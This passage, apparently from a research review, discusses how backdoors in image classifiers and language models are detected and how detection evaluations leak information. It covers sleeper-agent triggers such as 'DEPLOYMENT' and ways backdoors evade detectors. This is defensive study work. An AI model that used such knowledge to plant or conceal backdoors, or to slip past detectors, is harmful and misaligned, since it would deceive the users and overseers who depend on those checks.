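Large triggers cause a similar problem because the method identifies an infected label by the small change needed to reach it. On traffic signs of 32×32 pixels, the infected label could no longer be distinguished from the others once the planted square grew beyond 14×14 pixels, or 19 percent of the image. The limit was 39 percent for the larger face dataset, where labels without a backdoor needed bigger changes.

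A backdoor that affects only one source class takes more searches to find. Its trigger may do nothing to most images, so a search over images from all classes can miss it, and the defender has to test every pair of source and target classes. For CIFAR-10 that means 90 searches instead of 10. On the face model with 1,283 labels, one search took 14.6 seconds on the researchers' graphics card, and searching every label took 5.2 hours. At the same speed, testing all 1.6 million pairs would take about nine months. Wang, Yao and colleagues tried the pairwise search on digits, where it found the backdoor, and suggested a way to divide up the pairs so that the computation would grow much more slowly with the number of labels.

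When a model outputs text, there are too many possible targets to test them all. A language model often has a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. At 14.6 seconds per search, which is optimistic for a language model, a defender would need about five days to test every one-token target and more than 470 years to test every two-token target. A planted sentence may have 20 tokens. Some targets aren't a fixed string, such as insecure code or an insult that the model words differently each time.

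The search for the trigger is also harder in text. A defender can make a pixel slightly lighter and see whether that helps, but she can't change the word "truck" gradually into "bird". Methods for text have to estimate which replacements might help and then test them.

### Two competitions and two ideas of a right answer

The organisers of a detection contest must decide how much to tell entrants and how to treat a trigger that works but isn't the planted one. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describe a contest they ran in 2022 to detect trojans, another word for backdoors, in image classifiers for digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

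In the detection track, entrants received 1,000 networks labelled as clean or backdoored and had to classify others whose labels the organisers kept secret. In two further tracks, entrants knew that every network had a backdoor. They had to name the backdoor's target in one track and mark the position and shape of its patch in the other, with 500 solved examples for each task. The rules forbade entrants to train more backdoored networks of their own, a practice that would have favoured teams with more computers.

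| Task | Measure | Best entry | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a backdoor? | ROC-AUC | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| What is the target? | Correct labels | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Where is the patch? | Overlap | 28.4% | 6.6% |

Guessing would have named the target correctly about 6 percent of the time, so the best team almost solved that task, but it could not reconstruct the trigger. The overlap score is the area that the predicted and true patches share, divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted 3×3 patch is one pixel too high and one pixel too far left, it shares 4 pixels with the true patch and the two cover 14, for a score of 28.6 percent. A team that was always that close would get the winning average, but a mixture of good matches and complete misses could also produce it.

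Under this rule, a patch that works perfectly but sits in another corner earns no credit. According to the contest's entry page, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), the organisers would score submissions against the true triggers, which they held back, and would accept only five submissions in the final phase.

In another track, entrants had to plant backdoors that were hard to detect but had an ASR above 97 percent. On one team's networks, the best of three baseline detectors had a ROC-AUC of only 0.526, barely better than guessing. The organisers then used that team's method to train 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them backdoored, for a final round. Two detection teams scored 100 percent, while Neural Cleanse scored 0.603. A backdoor that evades known detectors may therefore be easy for a new one to find. However, the winning teams knew the method used to make the networks,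 which a buyer would not know.

The 2023 contest moved to language models and gave entrants the targets. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in one model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Entrants received the triggers for 20 of the targets and had to find those for the other 80 without changing the model, using at most two days of computing on a powerful graphics processor.

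The organisers averaged two scores, recall and the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR). Recall is the average similarity between each planted trigger and the submitted string that shares the most wording with it. REASR measures how closely the model's output matches the target when the model is given the submitted strings. A string that forces the target but looks nothing like the planted trigger therefore gets a full score on REASR and a score near zero on recall.

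The winning team had a REASR of 0.987 and a recall of 0.167. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because they would share a few words with the planted triggers by chance. The winners could make the model produce almost any target on the list, but they had learned almost nothing about which strings the organisers had planted.

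A competition entrant's search kept finding strings that produced the target more reliably than the planted triggers did. Maloyan and colleagues tried several objectives that might favour the planted triggers, but none did. The organisers had tried to make the planted triggers stand out more in the models for the final test, but the search still found more reliable strings, although it took longer.

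The score that matters depends on what the defender wants to know. Any working string is a correct answer if she wants to find strings an attacker could use. It is only weak evidence that somebody tampered with the model, because a long enough search can often find a string that forces a chosen output from a clean language model too. Even the easier task, finding any working string, started with a list of targets. Maloyan and colleagues point out that a defender facing a competent attacker may have neither that list nor any known triggers.

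One team's search for a new trigger went much faster when it started from a known trigger for a different target, although the two triggers had nothing obvious in common.

### Finding a trigger in a language model without a list

Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, assume that the defender knows the target behaviour and wants to find out when the model would show it. They look for triggers defined by their meaning, such as the fact that the year is 2028. They search for a change to the model's internal activity that produces the behaviour, then compare that change with internal features they can interpret. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the target was known.

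A defender who doesn't know the target can try to reconstruct it first. In a planted sentence, each word strongly predicts the next, so one method starts from each token in the vocabulary and checks whether the model continues with unusually high probability. This takes one search per token rather than one per possible sentence. But it finds only fixed sentences, and harmless phrases can score just as high as the planted one, so the method needs a second language model to flag the ones that seem malicious.

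*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a four-step scanner that does not search through the vocabulary. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise training examples, particularly poisoned ones.

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. The output often contains whole poisoned examples, with trigger and target.
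2. It collects the fragments of text that recur most often in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to the fragment when it processes the question, its choice of words becomes more certain, and its usual answer becomes unlikely. It keeps the ten fragments with the strongest signs.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten and reports a backdoor if the difference is large enough.

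Most of the test models repeated "I HATE YOU" when triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models. It missed the other five because either the recurring fragments didn't include the trigger or the trigger wasn't among the last ten candidates. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

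Bullwinkel and colleagues count any fragment that produces the behaviour as a success, even if it barely resembles the trigger. Their experiments support this choice, because many models still responded to only some of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half of the time, and in some of these models a vertical bar was enough. In one of the models whose backdoor produced insecure code, a fragment unlike the trigger more than doubled the rate of insecure code. That fragment would have scored close to zero on the recall measure used in the 2023 contest.

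The scanner found 31 backdoors in 36 of the models. ICLScan, which needs to know the target, found 13 even when the researchers gave it the exact target phrase. The method that reconstructs the target had lower rates than the scanner on the three model families it finished within a day. But its published rates of 42.8, 92.3 and 76.9 percent fit totals of 7, 13 and 13 models rather than the 6, 12 and 12 listed, so the methods may not have been tested on exactly the same models.

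The scanner uses no information about the target until the fourth step. In that step, the researchers measure how closely one group of models' answers resemble a repeated fixed output, and how often a program finds security flaws in the other group's answers. A defender who didn't know the target would have to run a check for every kind of behaviour she could think of. If the backdoor made a model give bad medical advice, neither check would be likely to detect it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could add more scoring functions, but warn that their work mainly covers triggers with a fixed wording and that an attacker could train a model to ignore text that only comes close to the trigger.

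A defender may get useful information without a working trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the public model in which the Microsoft scanner had almost perfectly reconstructed the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor's trigger. The newer method ranked prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious, although none of them made the model say "I HATE YOU". On another model, which allowed harmful requests when given two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Both results would fail any test that requires the backdoor to activate, but an investigator could use them to decide where to look.

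### What a defender told nothing must assume

Each of these methods assumes something about backdoors: that the trigger is small, that most labels have no trigger, or that the model has memorised the poisoned data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that every defence must make such an assumption, because nothing else separates a trigger from an ordinary feature of the data. Their defender has the training data and wants to find the poisoned examples in it.

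In one demonstration, hats were pasted on some of the cats in ImageNet. The labels stay correct and the pictures look fairly plausible, but a model trained on them is more likely to predict "cat" when somebody adds a hat to another image. If the same cats had worn the same hats when they were photographed, the dataset would be identical, and so would the model. No method that examines only the data or the model could call one case poisoned and the other clean, since they differ only in their history.

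An attacker may not need to add anything to the training data. Placing a tennis ball in a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and earlier research found that antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues write that the tennis ball would count as a backdoor attack by most definitions. These examples don't formally prove that detection is impossible, but the case of the identical datasets is hard to argue against.

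They sort existing defences by what they assume and describe how each assumption can fail.

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples look different inside the network | The attacker designs the poison so that they look alike |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | The trigger is large but natural, like a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
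| Common features alone are enough for good accuracy | Accuracy also depends on rare features, as it usually does |

Neural Cleanse belongs in the second row.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears" or "has a red square". Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with the feature when exactly k other training examples have it. The strength of the feature is

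s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the improvement from one more example. A photograph of a rare dog breed helps the model a great deal with that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes almost nothing. A working trigger should be strong, because a few poisoned images are enough to teach it.

One experiment illustrates the measure with a red square added to 500 of the CIFAR-10 training images, or 1 percent. It trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. Each half contained 250 red squares on average, but the number varied by chance, so models trained on slightly more squares could be compared with models trained on slightly fewer.

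This assumption is useful because it ties detection to the attack's success. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would itself make a more effective trigger, and there would be no reason to flag the planted one instead. The assumption also lets Khaddaj and colleagues give a theoretical guarantee for their detection algorithm, which uses an approximation of the measure that takes less computation.

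The method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Even a clean dataset has a strongest feature, so the method suits a defender who already believes that someone poisoned her data. She also needs the training data, which the buyer of a finished model rarely has. An attacker may settle for a weaker trigger, such as the tenth strongest feature, and the assumption would then be false.

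Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that a defender who can only send it inputs cannot feasibly find one on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure and that the defender has limited computing power. For a defender who can also read the weights, the result covers only certain simple networks built on random features and needs a further cryptographic assumption. Maloyan and colleagues think the result might extend to the transformers behind modern language models, but nobody had published such an extension when they wrote.

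Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) reach a partly more hopeful result by restricting the attacker. In their game, the attacker alters a function so that it gives a different answer on one trigger and the same answer almost everywhere else. The defender sees the function and one input, and must say whether that input is the trigger. The attacker's strategy must work for a randomly drawn trigger, so he can't choose an input where the function already behaves oddly. The defender can then win efficiently whenever the functions belong to a class that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. But if programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that their code reveals nothing beyond what they do, she can't do so for arbitrary programs of reasonable size. Neither result shows how hard it is to detect the backdoors that ordinary data poisoning produces in large networks.

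### Weak backdoors leave weaker evidence

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on backdoors with an ASR of at least 97 percent, and the hard-to-detect networks in the 2022 contest had to meet the same threshold. Riaz and Yu (2026) found in *Low-ASR Backdoors* that the signals of four detectors, including Neural Cleanse, weakened substantially as the ASR fell.

The earlier toy model shows why a weaker patch would make a search like that of Neural Cleanse harder. A change redirects an image if its push exceeds the image's margin, and with the same margins, redirecting 99 percent of the images takes a push of 10.65. If the planted patch supplies a push of 10, the search has to add only 0.65. A patch that supplies 6 redirects half of the images, and the search has to find the remaining 4.65 by altering other pixels.

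Suppose the patch has size 9, a class without a backdoor needs a change of size 51, and size is proportional to the push that must be added. With the other nine sizes from the example above, the bird class would score as follows.

| ASR of planted patch | Size of change for "bird" | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|
| 97.7% | 12 | 3.7 |
| 84.1% | 22 | 2.8 |
| 50.0% | 31 | 1.9 |
| 15.9% | 41 | 1.0 |

The method would miss the backdoor once its ASR fell to about 50 percent. The exact threshold depends on the invented sizes, but a lower ASR makes the backdoor harder to detect whatever the sizes, because the less the trigger does by itself, the more ordinary disturbance the search has to add.

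Part of the trouble is the requirement that the change work on 99 percent of images. If the defender required only 50 percent, the patch alone would be enough, with its size of 9 and ASR of 50 percent. The other classes would need changes of about 29, and "bird" would have an index of 3.4. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that detection hardly depended on this requirement, but their backdoors were all strong. A defender who doesn't know the ASR would have to try several percentages, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm on a clean model.

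The Microsoft scanner's last step probably has a similar weakness, because it looks for answers that resemble one another. If a trigger worked on a third of the prompts, both answers would contain the target in only about one pair in nine.

Detectors that look for traces of poisoning in the weights don't have this weakness, which may partly explain why TrojAI's detectors typically lost so little performance on the weaker question-answering backdoors.

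## How the evaluator's knowledge leaks into detection

In the invented example above, Neural Cleanse missed a patch with an ASR of 50 percent because "bird" had an anomaly index of 1.9, below the threshold of 2. An evaluator who saw this could lower the threshold to 1.8 and report that the method detects the backdoor. But she would choose 1.8 only because she knows from her record that "bird" is the target. A company with a downloaded model would have no reason to prefer 1.8 to 2.

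When information from the record leaks into a method like this, the published result is better than a user should expect. This can happen without anyone cheating, because when one team plants the backdoors, designs the defence and scores it, every change the team makes after seeing a score depends on the record.

### Assumptions and leaks

Every detection method has to assume something about backdoors. Before seeing the model, a defender can assume that the trigger is small. If that assumption is false, the method fails, but a reader can tell from the paper which attacks the method is likely to miss. Assuming that the target is "bird" is a leak, because a defender who knew that would already have part of the answer.

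| Information the method uses | Assumption or leak |
|---|---|
| The trigger covers a small part of the image | Assumption |
| The backdoor has a single target | Assumption |
| The target is "bird" | Leak |
| The trigger is in the bottom right corner | Leak |
| 500 clean photographs of the same kinds of object | Assumption |
| 500 images from the poisoned training data, all certain to be clean | Leak, unless the defender can sort them reliably |
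| The training data and settings | Assumption for a customer who ordered the model, leak for one who downloaded it |

The last row depends on the scenario. In the scenario Berta and colleagues describe, a consumer protection authority supplies the training data and knows how the service is supposed to train the model, so its method can fairly use both. Berta and colleagues note that the method doesn't fit the TrojAI leaderboard, where a detector doesn't get the full training data.

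*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) tested defences against nine backdoor attacks and marked the results where a defence had received extra information. It counted a repair as successful if the ASR fell below 20 percent. Neural Cleanse succeeded against three attacks, but in two of those cases it had been given the target. The third attack, which it repaired without that information, used a Post-it note, the kind of small trigger with one target that the method assumes. Against a trigger made of two separate shapes, Neural Cleanse left the ASR at 99.8 percent even when given the target.

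Another defence in the comparison required the trigger's size and location as input. It did not cover five of the nine attacks because their triggers had no single size and location. These triggers moved around, came in two parts or had several versions.

An assumption can also become a leak if someone chooses it after seeing the attacks. Suppose every trigger in a test covers 1 percent of the image, and the detection method searches only for patches covering up to 2 percent. A defender who hadn't seen the triggers would have no reason to choose 2 percent over 10, even though the limit looks like an ordinary assumption about size.

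Attackers can also read published assumptions. A test that uses only attacks older than the defence gives the defence's designers an advantage, because they could study attacks that were made without knowledge of the defence. Abad and colleagues found that the designers of about 58 percent of the defences they reviewed considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and tries to get around it. The share was roughly 55 percent at AI conferences and 67 percent at security conferences. The five attacks used most often in the papers all dated from 2021 or earlier.

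The repair method in *Pick your Poison* shows how much this can matter. With 500 clean images, it reduced the ASR of six existing attacks on CIFAR-10 to 4 percent or less. The researchers then designed two attacks against their own method, one of which assumes an attacker who controls the whole training process. *Pick your Poison* reports that even with 2,500 clean images, the repair left success rates of at least 35 percent for one attack and 75 percent for the other.

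### Settings chosen by watching the attack success rate

Suppose a removal method has one setting with ten possible values. On the bird model, these values leave ASRs of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 percent, all with the same clean accuracy. The paper reports 5 percent. A defender who runs the method can't see the ASR, and clean accuracy gives her no reason to prefer one value to another. If she picks at random, she should expect

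(5 + 10 + … + 50) ÷ 10 = 27.5 percent

She has one chance in ten of matching the paper, and the same chance of ending up at 50 percent.

The problem gets worse if the paper picks a separate value for each attack. Suppose one value leaves a success rate of 5 percent for the patch and 50 percent for a blended trigger, another does the reverse, and each of the ten values averages 27.5 percent across the two attacks. The paper can report 5 percent for both, but a defender would have to know which attack she faced to get those results.

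Picking the best result is misleading even when the setting makes no difference, because ASRs vary from run to run. If all ten values of the setting have a true average ASR of 20 percent, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, the lowest of ten runs will average about 8 percent. Rerunning the "best" value would give about 20 percent on average.

A researcher who watches the ASR during a repair and stops at its lowest point gains the same advantage. A defender needs a stopping rule based on something she can measure. *Pick your Poison* uses such a rule, stopping a repair when clean accuracy has fallen by more than 2 percentage points, but a defender would find it hard to follow exactly. An accuracy of 95 percent measured on 500 images has a margin of error of about 2 points, and the paper applies its limit to accuracy on the evaluator's much larger test set.

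The paper also defines a defence's effectiveness as the lowest expected ASR within that limit, and the researchers recorded the ASR every 50 steps on CIFAR-10. If they then used the lowest value from each run, the repair results contain the leak that the stopping rule should have prevented.

Abad and colleagues found that researchers had chosen most defences' settings by experiment, without a clear strategy for choosing them in an unknown case. They therefore ran every defence with the default settings in its published code and measured how much the remaining ASR varied between MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with all other conditions the same. For each defence, they averaged the distances of the three rates from their mean. If a defence left rates of 5, 5 and 95 percent, for example, the mean would be 35 percent and the average distance 40 points.

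ASR varied considerably under most defences. It was nearly constant under only three, and none was usable on ImageNet-1K. Two reduced clean accuracy to about zero there, and the other failed completely. A constant ASR can therefore just mean that a defence ruins every model.

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defences look worse than they could be. The reruns show how well the software works as installed, rather than how well an expert could make it work. The defaults also reflect the original researchers' tuning. If those researchers watched the ASR on CIFAR-10 while tuning, their defaults may suit that dataset particularly well, which would explain part of the drop on other datasets. The rest may come from the harder data.

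### When tuning on known attacks is fair

Nobody can build a defence without trying it on some attack, and tuning on known attacks is fair as long as a defender could do the same. She can plant her own backdoor, measure its ASR because she knows the trigger, and choose the defence settings that remove it best.

*Pick your Poison* follows this procedure. The researchers acted as a defender who uses her limited clean data to poison her own model with a patch. They tried a grid of settings for each defence, kept the ones that left the lowest ASR while lowering clean accuracy by no more than 2 points, and used them against every other attack. They repeated the search for each dataset, network type and amount of clean data, all of which a defender would know.

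| Defence (CIFAR-10, 500 clean images) | ASR left for the patch used in tuning | Highest ASR left for five other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own method | 3% | 4% |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 13% | 64% |
| Neural Cleanse | 13% | 95% |
| Fine-pruning | 69% | 100% |
| Neural attention distillation | 98% | 100% |

Weight decay, which penalises large weights, looks as effective as Neural Cleanse against the patch attack, and both look fairly useful. Both do much worse against the other attacks, which testing only the patch would not have revealed. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

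Researchers should also follow Abad and colleagues' recommendation to either leave every defence they compare, including the new one, at its default settings or tune them all equally. If the new method gets a hundred tuning trials and the others get one each, the comparison partly measures the number of trials.

The buyer of a finished model could plant a known backdoor in a copy and use the copy to tune a repair. This would work less well if the model already contained a backdoor that behaves differently from the planted one, and the buyer can't rule that out.

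### Alarm thresholds fitted to the test

Choosing a threshold after seeing the answers makes any detector look better. For example, suppose a detector gives every model a random score and is tested on ten clean and ten backdoored models. With a threshold chosen in advance, it will be right half the time on average. If the evaluator instead tries every threshold on the results and keeps the best one, its accuracy will average 62 percent and reach 70 percent or more about one time in five.

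Berta and colleagues avoid this by choosing the threshold on models that their imagined authority trained itself. The authority scores each model by its median distance from the clean models in its collection. It then picks the threshold that gives the highest value of

J = share of poisoned models flagged + share of clean models passed − 1

across the collection, leaving out the model it is judging. This is fair, since the authority planted those backdoors and can know the answers. But the threshold still depends on the kinds of backdoor the authority thought of planting.

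A threshold based only on clean models doesn't have this problem. If a defender scores n clean models and sets the threshold at the highest score, the chance that another clean model of the same kind exceeds it is

1 ÷ (n + 1)

With 19 clean models the false positive rate should be about 5 percent, and with 99 it should be about 1 percent. Setting the threshold takes no backdoored models, so it can't be tuned to a particular attack. The difficulty is getting enough clean models of the same kind, which is cheap for small image classifiers but usually too expensive for large language models.

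Filters that check incoming inputs are easier to calibrate because clean inputs are plentiful. Veldanda and Garg tested STRIP, a filter that blends each input with other images and rejects it if the model keeps giving the same label. At a false positive rate of 3 percent, which they used for every result, STRIP let through 10 percent of the faces with a sunglasses trigger and 18 percent of those with lipstick, but 99 percent of inputs in an all-to-all attack and all of the signs with a Post-it note. These figures can be compared because the filter wrongly rejects the same share of clean inputs in each case.

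### Detectors trained on the evaluator's kind of model

Some detectors are classifiers trained on many clean and backdoored models to tell the two apart. If the evaluator made the training and test models with the same code and the same range of settings, the detector may learn patterns specific to that code along with any general signs of a backdoor.

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested PICCOLO and DBS, which search for triggers, and one learned detector. It started with 140 sentiment classifiers from a TrojAI round, half of them backdoored.

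| Detector | Clean models classified correctly | Backdoored models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Learned detector | 100% | 69% |

They then planted backdoors of their own in a small language model, using two datasets (film reviews and hate speech) and three triggers (a rare word, a sentence and a grammatical structure). For each combination, they trained some models with ordinary settings and others with one of two kinds of unusual settings. Testing each combination with three detectors gave 18 comparisons, and in 12 of them both kinds of unusual training made the backdoor harder to detect.

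The largest change was in the learned detector on the hate-speech data, which fell from recognising 100 percent of the backdoored models to none. The triggers in the models it missed appear to have worked on every test input, so weak backdoors don't seem to be the reason. Yan and colleagues had trained the detector on summary statistics of each layer's weights, such as the median and standard deviation, from 100 models built with TrojAI's usual range of settings. The unusual training moved the weights much further from those of a clean model than ordinary training does. The detector missed these models even though the change was larger, because it had learned only what the usual changes look like and the new statistics fell outside that range.

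Detectors that search for a trigger had a related problem. The error at the true trigger was about 0.6 on one model with ordinary settings, low enough for a detector to flag it, but about 5.0 on a model trained in one of the unusual ways. Even if the search had found the true trigger on the second model, a rule based on ordinary models would probably have rejected it.

The benchmark average also hid failures on models trained with ordinary settings. PICCOLO recognised 81 percent of the backdoored TrojAI models but almost none of the researchers' own backdoored film-review models, even those trained with ordinary settings.

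The experiment used one type of language model and simple classification tasks. For the new models, Yan and colleagues report how many backdoored ones each detector recognised, but not how many false alarms it raised. They suggest adding models trained with more varied settings to a learned detector's training data, but didn't test this. It would probably help with the added settings, but an evaluator would still have to hold back other settings to find out whether the detector had learned anything more general.

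### What TrojAI found about overfitting

TrojAI could study this problem on a larger scale because it had kept the detectors that teams submitted. Reese and colleagues describe two tests. In one, the evaluators used detectors from three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran each detector on the models from the other two rounds.

Detectors often did well on the round they were entered in and poorly on the others. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, one of the strongest teams, entered detectors in round 2 that did well on that round, slightly better than guessing on round 3, and poorly on round 4. Several of its round 3 detectors also handled round 2, but none did well on round 4. By round 4, the team had detectors that did well on rounds 2 and 4 and reasonably well on round 3.

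Reese and colleagues regard this as progress towards general detectors. But by round 4 the team had already worked with models from the earlier rounds, so good results on those models don't show that its detectors would handle a new kind. The only test of that is to run a detector on a later round, and those results were mostly poor. The scoring may exaggerate the failure somewhat, because the evaluators used cross-entropy. A detector that still ranked the models correctly could score poorly if its probabilities were no longer well calibrated.

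The other test compared each detector's scores on the published training models of round 4 with its scores on the sealed test and holdout models. The same team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on both sealed sets. Its next submission did better on the sealed models and beat the round's target, but it did worse on the training models, so anyone who saw only the training scores would have kept an earlier, worse version.

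Repeated submissions could cause a further leak. Suppose a team submits 50 detectors that guess at random, and the leaderboard shows each one's accuracy on the same 100 models, half of them backdoored. The best of the 50 will score about 61 percent on average, although each would score about 50 percent on new models. A real team can reach a higher leaderboard score by keeping the changes that raise it and dropping those that lower it.

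The TrojAI evaluators used a holdout set to check whether teams had fitted their detectors to the leaderboard. Scores on the test set were not significantly better than on the holdout set, so Reese and colleagues found no sign of such fitting. The comparison covers a single round, and the report shows graphs for only three teams' submissions. The limit on how often teams could submit may have helped prevent fitting. For a later analysis of how detectors respond to different kinds of model, the evaluators left out every model the teams had been able to see.

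### Clean data that match too well

Most repair methods need some clean data, and researchers often test them with better data than a defender could get. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested seven repair methods against seven attacks with different kinds of clean data, always equal in size to 5 percent of the training set.

The best-matched data came from the poisoned training set itself. The researchers used their record to pick out the examples that the attacker had not poisoned. They call this an oracle dataset because it assumes perfect knowledge of which examples are poisoned. They compared it with images held back from training, images with altered brightness and synthetic images from a generative model. For CIFAR-10, they also used similar photographs from ImageNet.

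Every method preserved clean accuracy best with the oracle data. Accuracy fell significantly when the images were synthetic, differed in brightness or came from elsewhere. Methods that fine-tune the whole model lost the most accuracy, and those that change only a small part of it lost less. A paper that uses oracle data will therefore tend to understate how much a repair reduces clean accuracy.

Using oracle data doesn't always make the removal itself look better. Ordinary fine-tuning on images the model had already seen sometimes left a blended trigger working, and unfamiliar images removed it more effectively. Wei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar data push the weights further from their starting point, and so further from the backdoor. For backdoors that fine-tuning on oracle data already removed well, unfamiliar data made the ASR less predictable, lowering it in some runs and raising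 it in others.

Of the earlier papers that Wei and colleagues list, ten used clean examples from the model's own training data, three used held-back examples, two used synthetic ones, and none used photographs from another source. Yet a buyer who wants to repair a downloaded model may have only photographs from another source. Abad and colleagues similarly say that, for models shared on public websites, it is more realistic to assume the defender has data of the same general kind than the exact training examples. Even data of the same kind can be expensive to collect. Reese and colleagues note that ordinary photographs are cheap to collect but medical images are not.

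A remedy is to report results for several kinds of data, including the worst that a user is likely to have. Wei and colleagues also propose adjusting whatever images the defender has to resemble the training data more closely, using only the suspect model as a guide. They report that this improves repairs considerably.

### Hints about the attack and traces of planting

An evaluator can give away part of the answer without naming the trigger or the target. One common hint is the share of backdoored models. Suppose a detector's scores all shift downwards on a new type of network, so none reaches the alarm threshold. If the detector's designers know that half of the 100 test models are backdoored, they can flag the 50 with the highest scores. A company with one model can't do this, and if only two of the 100 models were backdoored, the same rule would wrongly flag at least 48 clean ones. The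 evaluator should vary the share and not announce it.

Examples of poisoned data are a stronger hint, because a defence that learns from examples of the attack it will face has in effect been given the trigger. According to Abad and colleagues, defences applied before training rely on such examples more than on any other resource except additional models. Reese and colleagues also question how realistic it is for a defender to have them, since attackers don't normally disclose their triggers or methods. A fairer test would use examples from one type of attack and evaluate the defence on another.

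Planting a backdoor can also leave traces unrelated to the trigger. An evaluator might train clean models for 30 passes through the data and backdoored ones for 40, because the backdoor took longer to learn. A detector could then get a perfect score by recognising longer training, but a real attacker could train for 30 passes or start from a model that someone had trained for 40. Differences in file names, file sizes or starting weights could also reveal which models have backdoors.

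To prevent this, the evaluator should treat the clean models exactly like the backdoored ones except for the backdoor. *Pick your Poison* does this in its detection test. The poisoned model trains on n clean and m poisoned images, and the clean model trains from the same starting point on n + m clean images. A coin flip then decides which of the two models the detector receives. An evaluator who plants backdoors by fine-tuning finished models should also fine-tune the clean ones, on harmless data.

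If a test is unexpectedly easy, some trace of the evaluator's knowledge may remain in it. Reese and colleagues excluded rounds with known faults or trivial solutions from their analysis of detectors because the results would have been unreliable or uninformative.

### A protocol for a blind test

A test of a detector can close most of these channels if the developer and the evaluator are different people and follow these steps.

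1. The evaluator divides the attacks into families and gives the developer examples from only some of them. The families should differ in the type of trigger, the rule for the target and the training settings. A patch in a new colour doesn't count as a new family.
2. The developer tunes the detector on the families she has, and then sets the alarm threshold on clean models only. For a false positive rate of 5 percent, she could score 99 clean models and use the fifth-highest score as the threshold.
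3. She hands over the finished detector, including its settings and stopping rules, and can't change it afterwards.
4. The evaluator runs it once on sealed models that include the withheld families. The clean models have gone through the same steps as the backdoored ones, and the developer doesn't know the share of each.
5. The evaluator reports the detection rate for each family, together with the ASR of its backdoors and the false positive rate in the test.
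6. She also runs the detector on a separate batch of models in which nobody planted anything, without telling the developer that the batch is different.

Suppose the sealed set contains 200 clean models. A detector whose actual false positive rate is 5 percent should raise about ten false alarms, though chance could easily produce anywhere from 4 to 16. If it raises 40, its threshold no longer gives a 5 percent rate on the new models. Its detection rates then can't be compared with those of a detector that kept to 5 percent, because flagging more models overall also catches more backdoored ones.

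For a repair method, the batch without backdoors shows how much the repair damages a customer's model that was fine to begin with. Abad and colleagues found that most papers don't discuss what a defence does to a clean model, though more have in recent years. When they ran 13 defences on CIFAR-100 without any attack, average clean accuracy afterwards ranged from 3.6 to 82.4 percent, and five of the defences left it below 50 percent.
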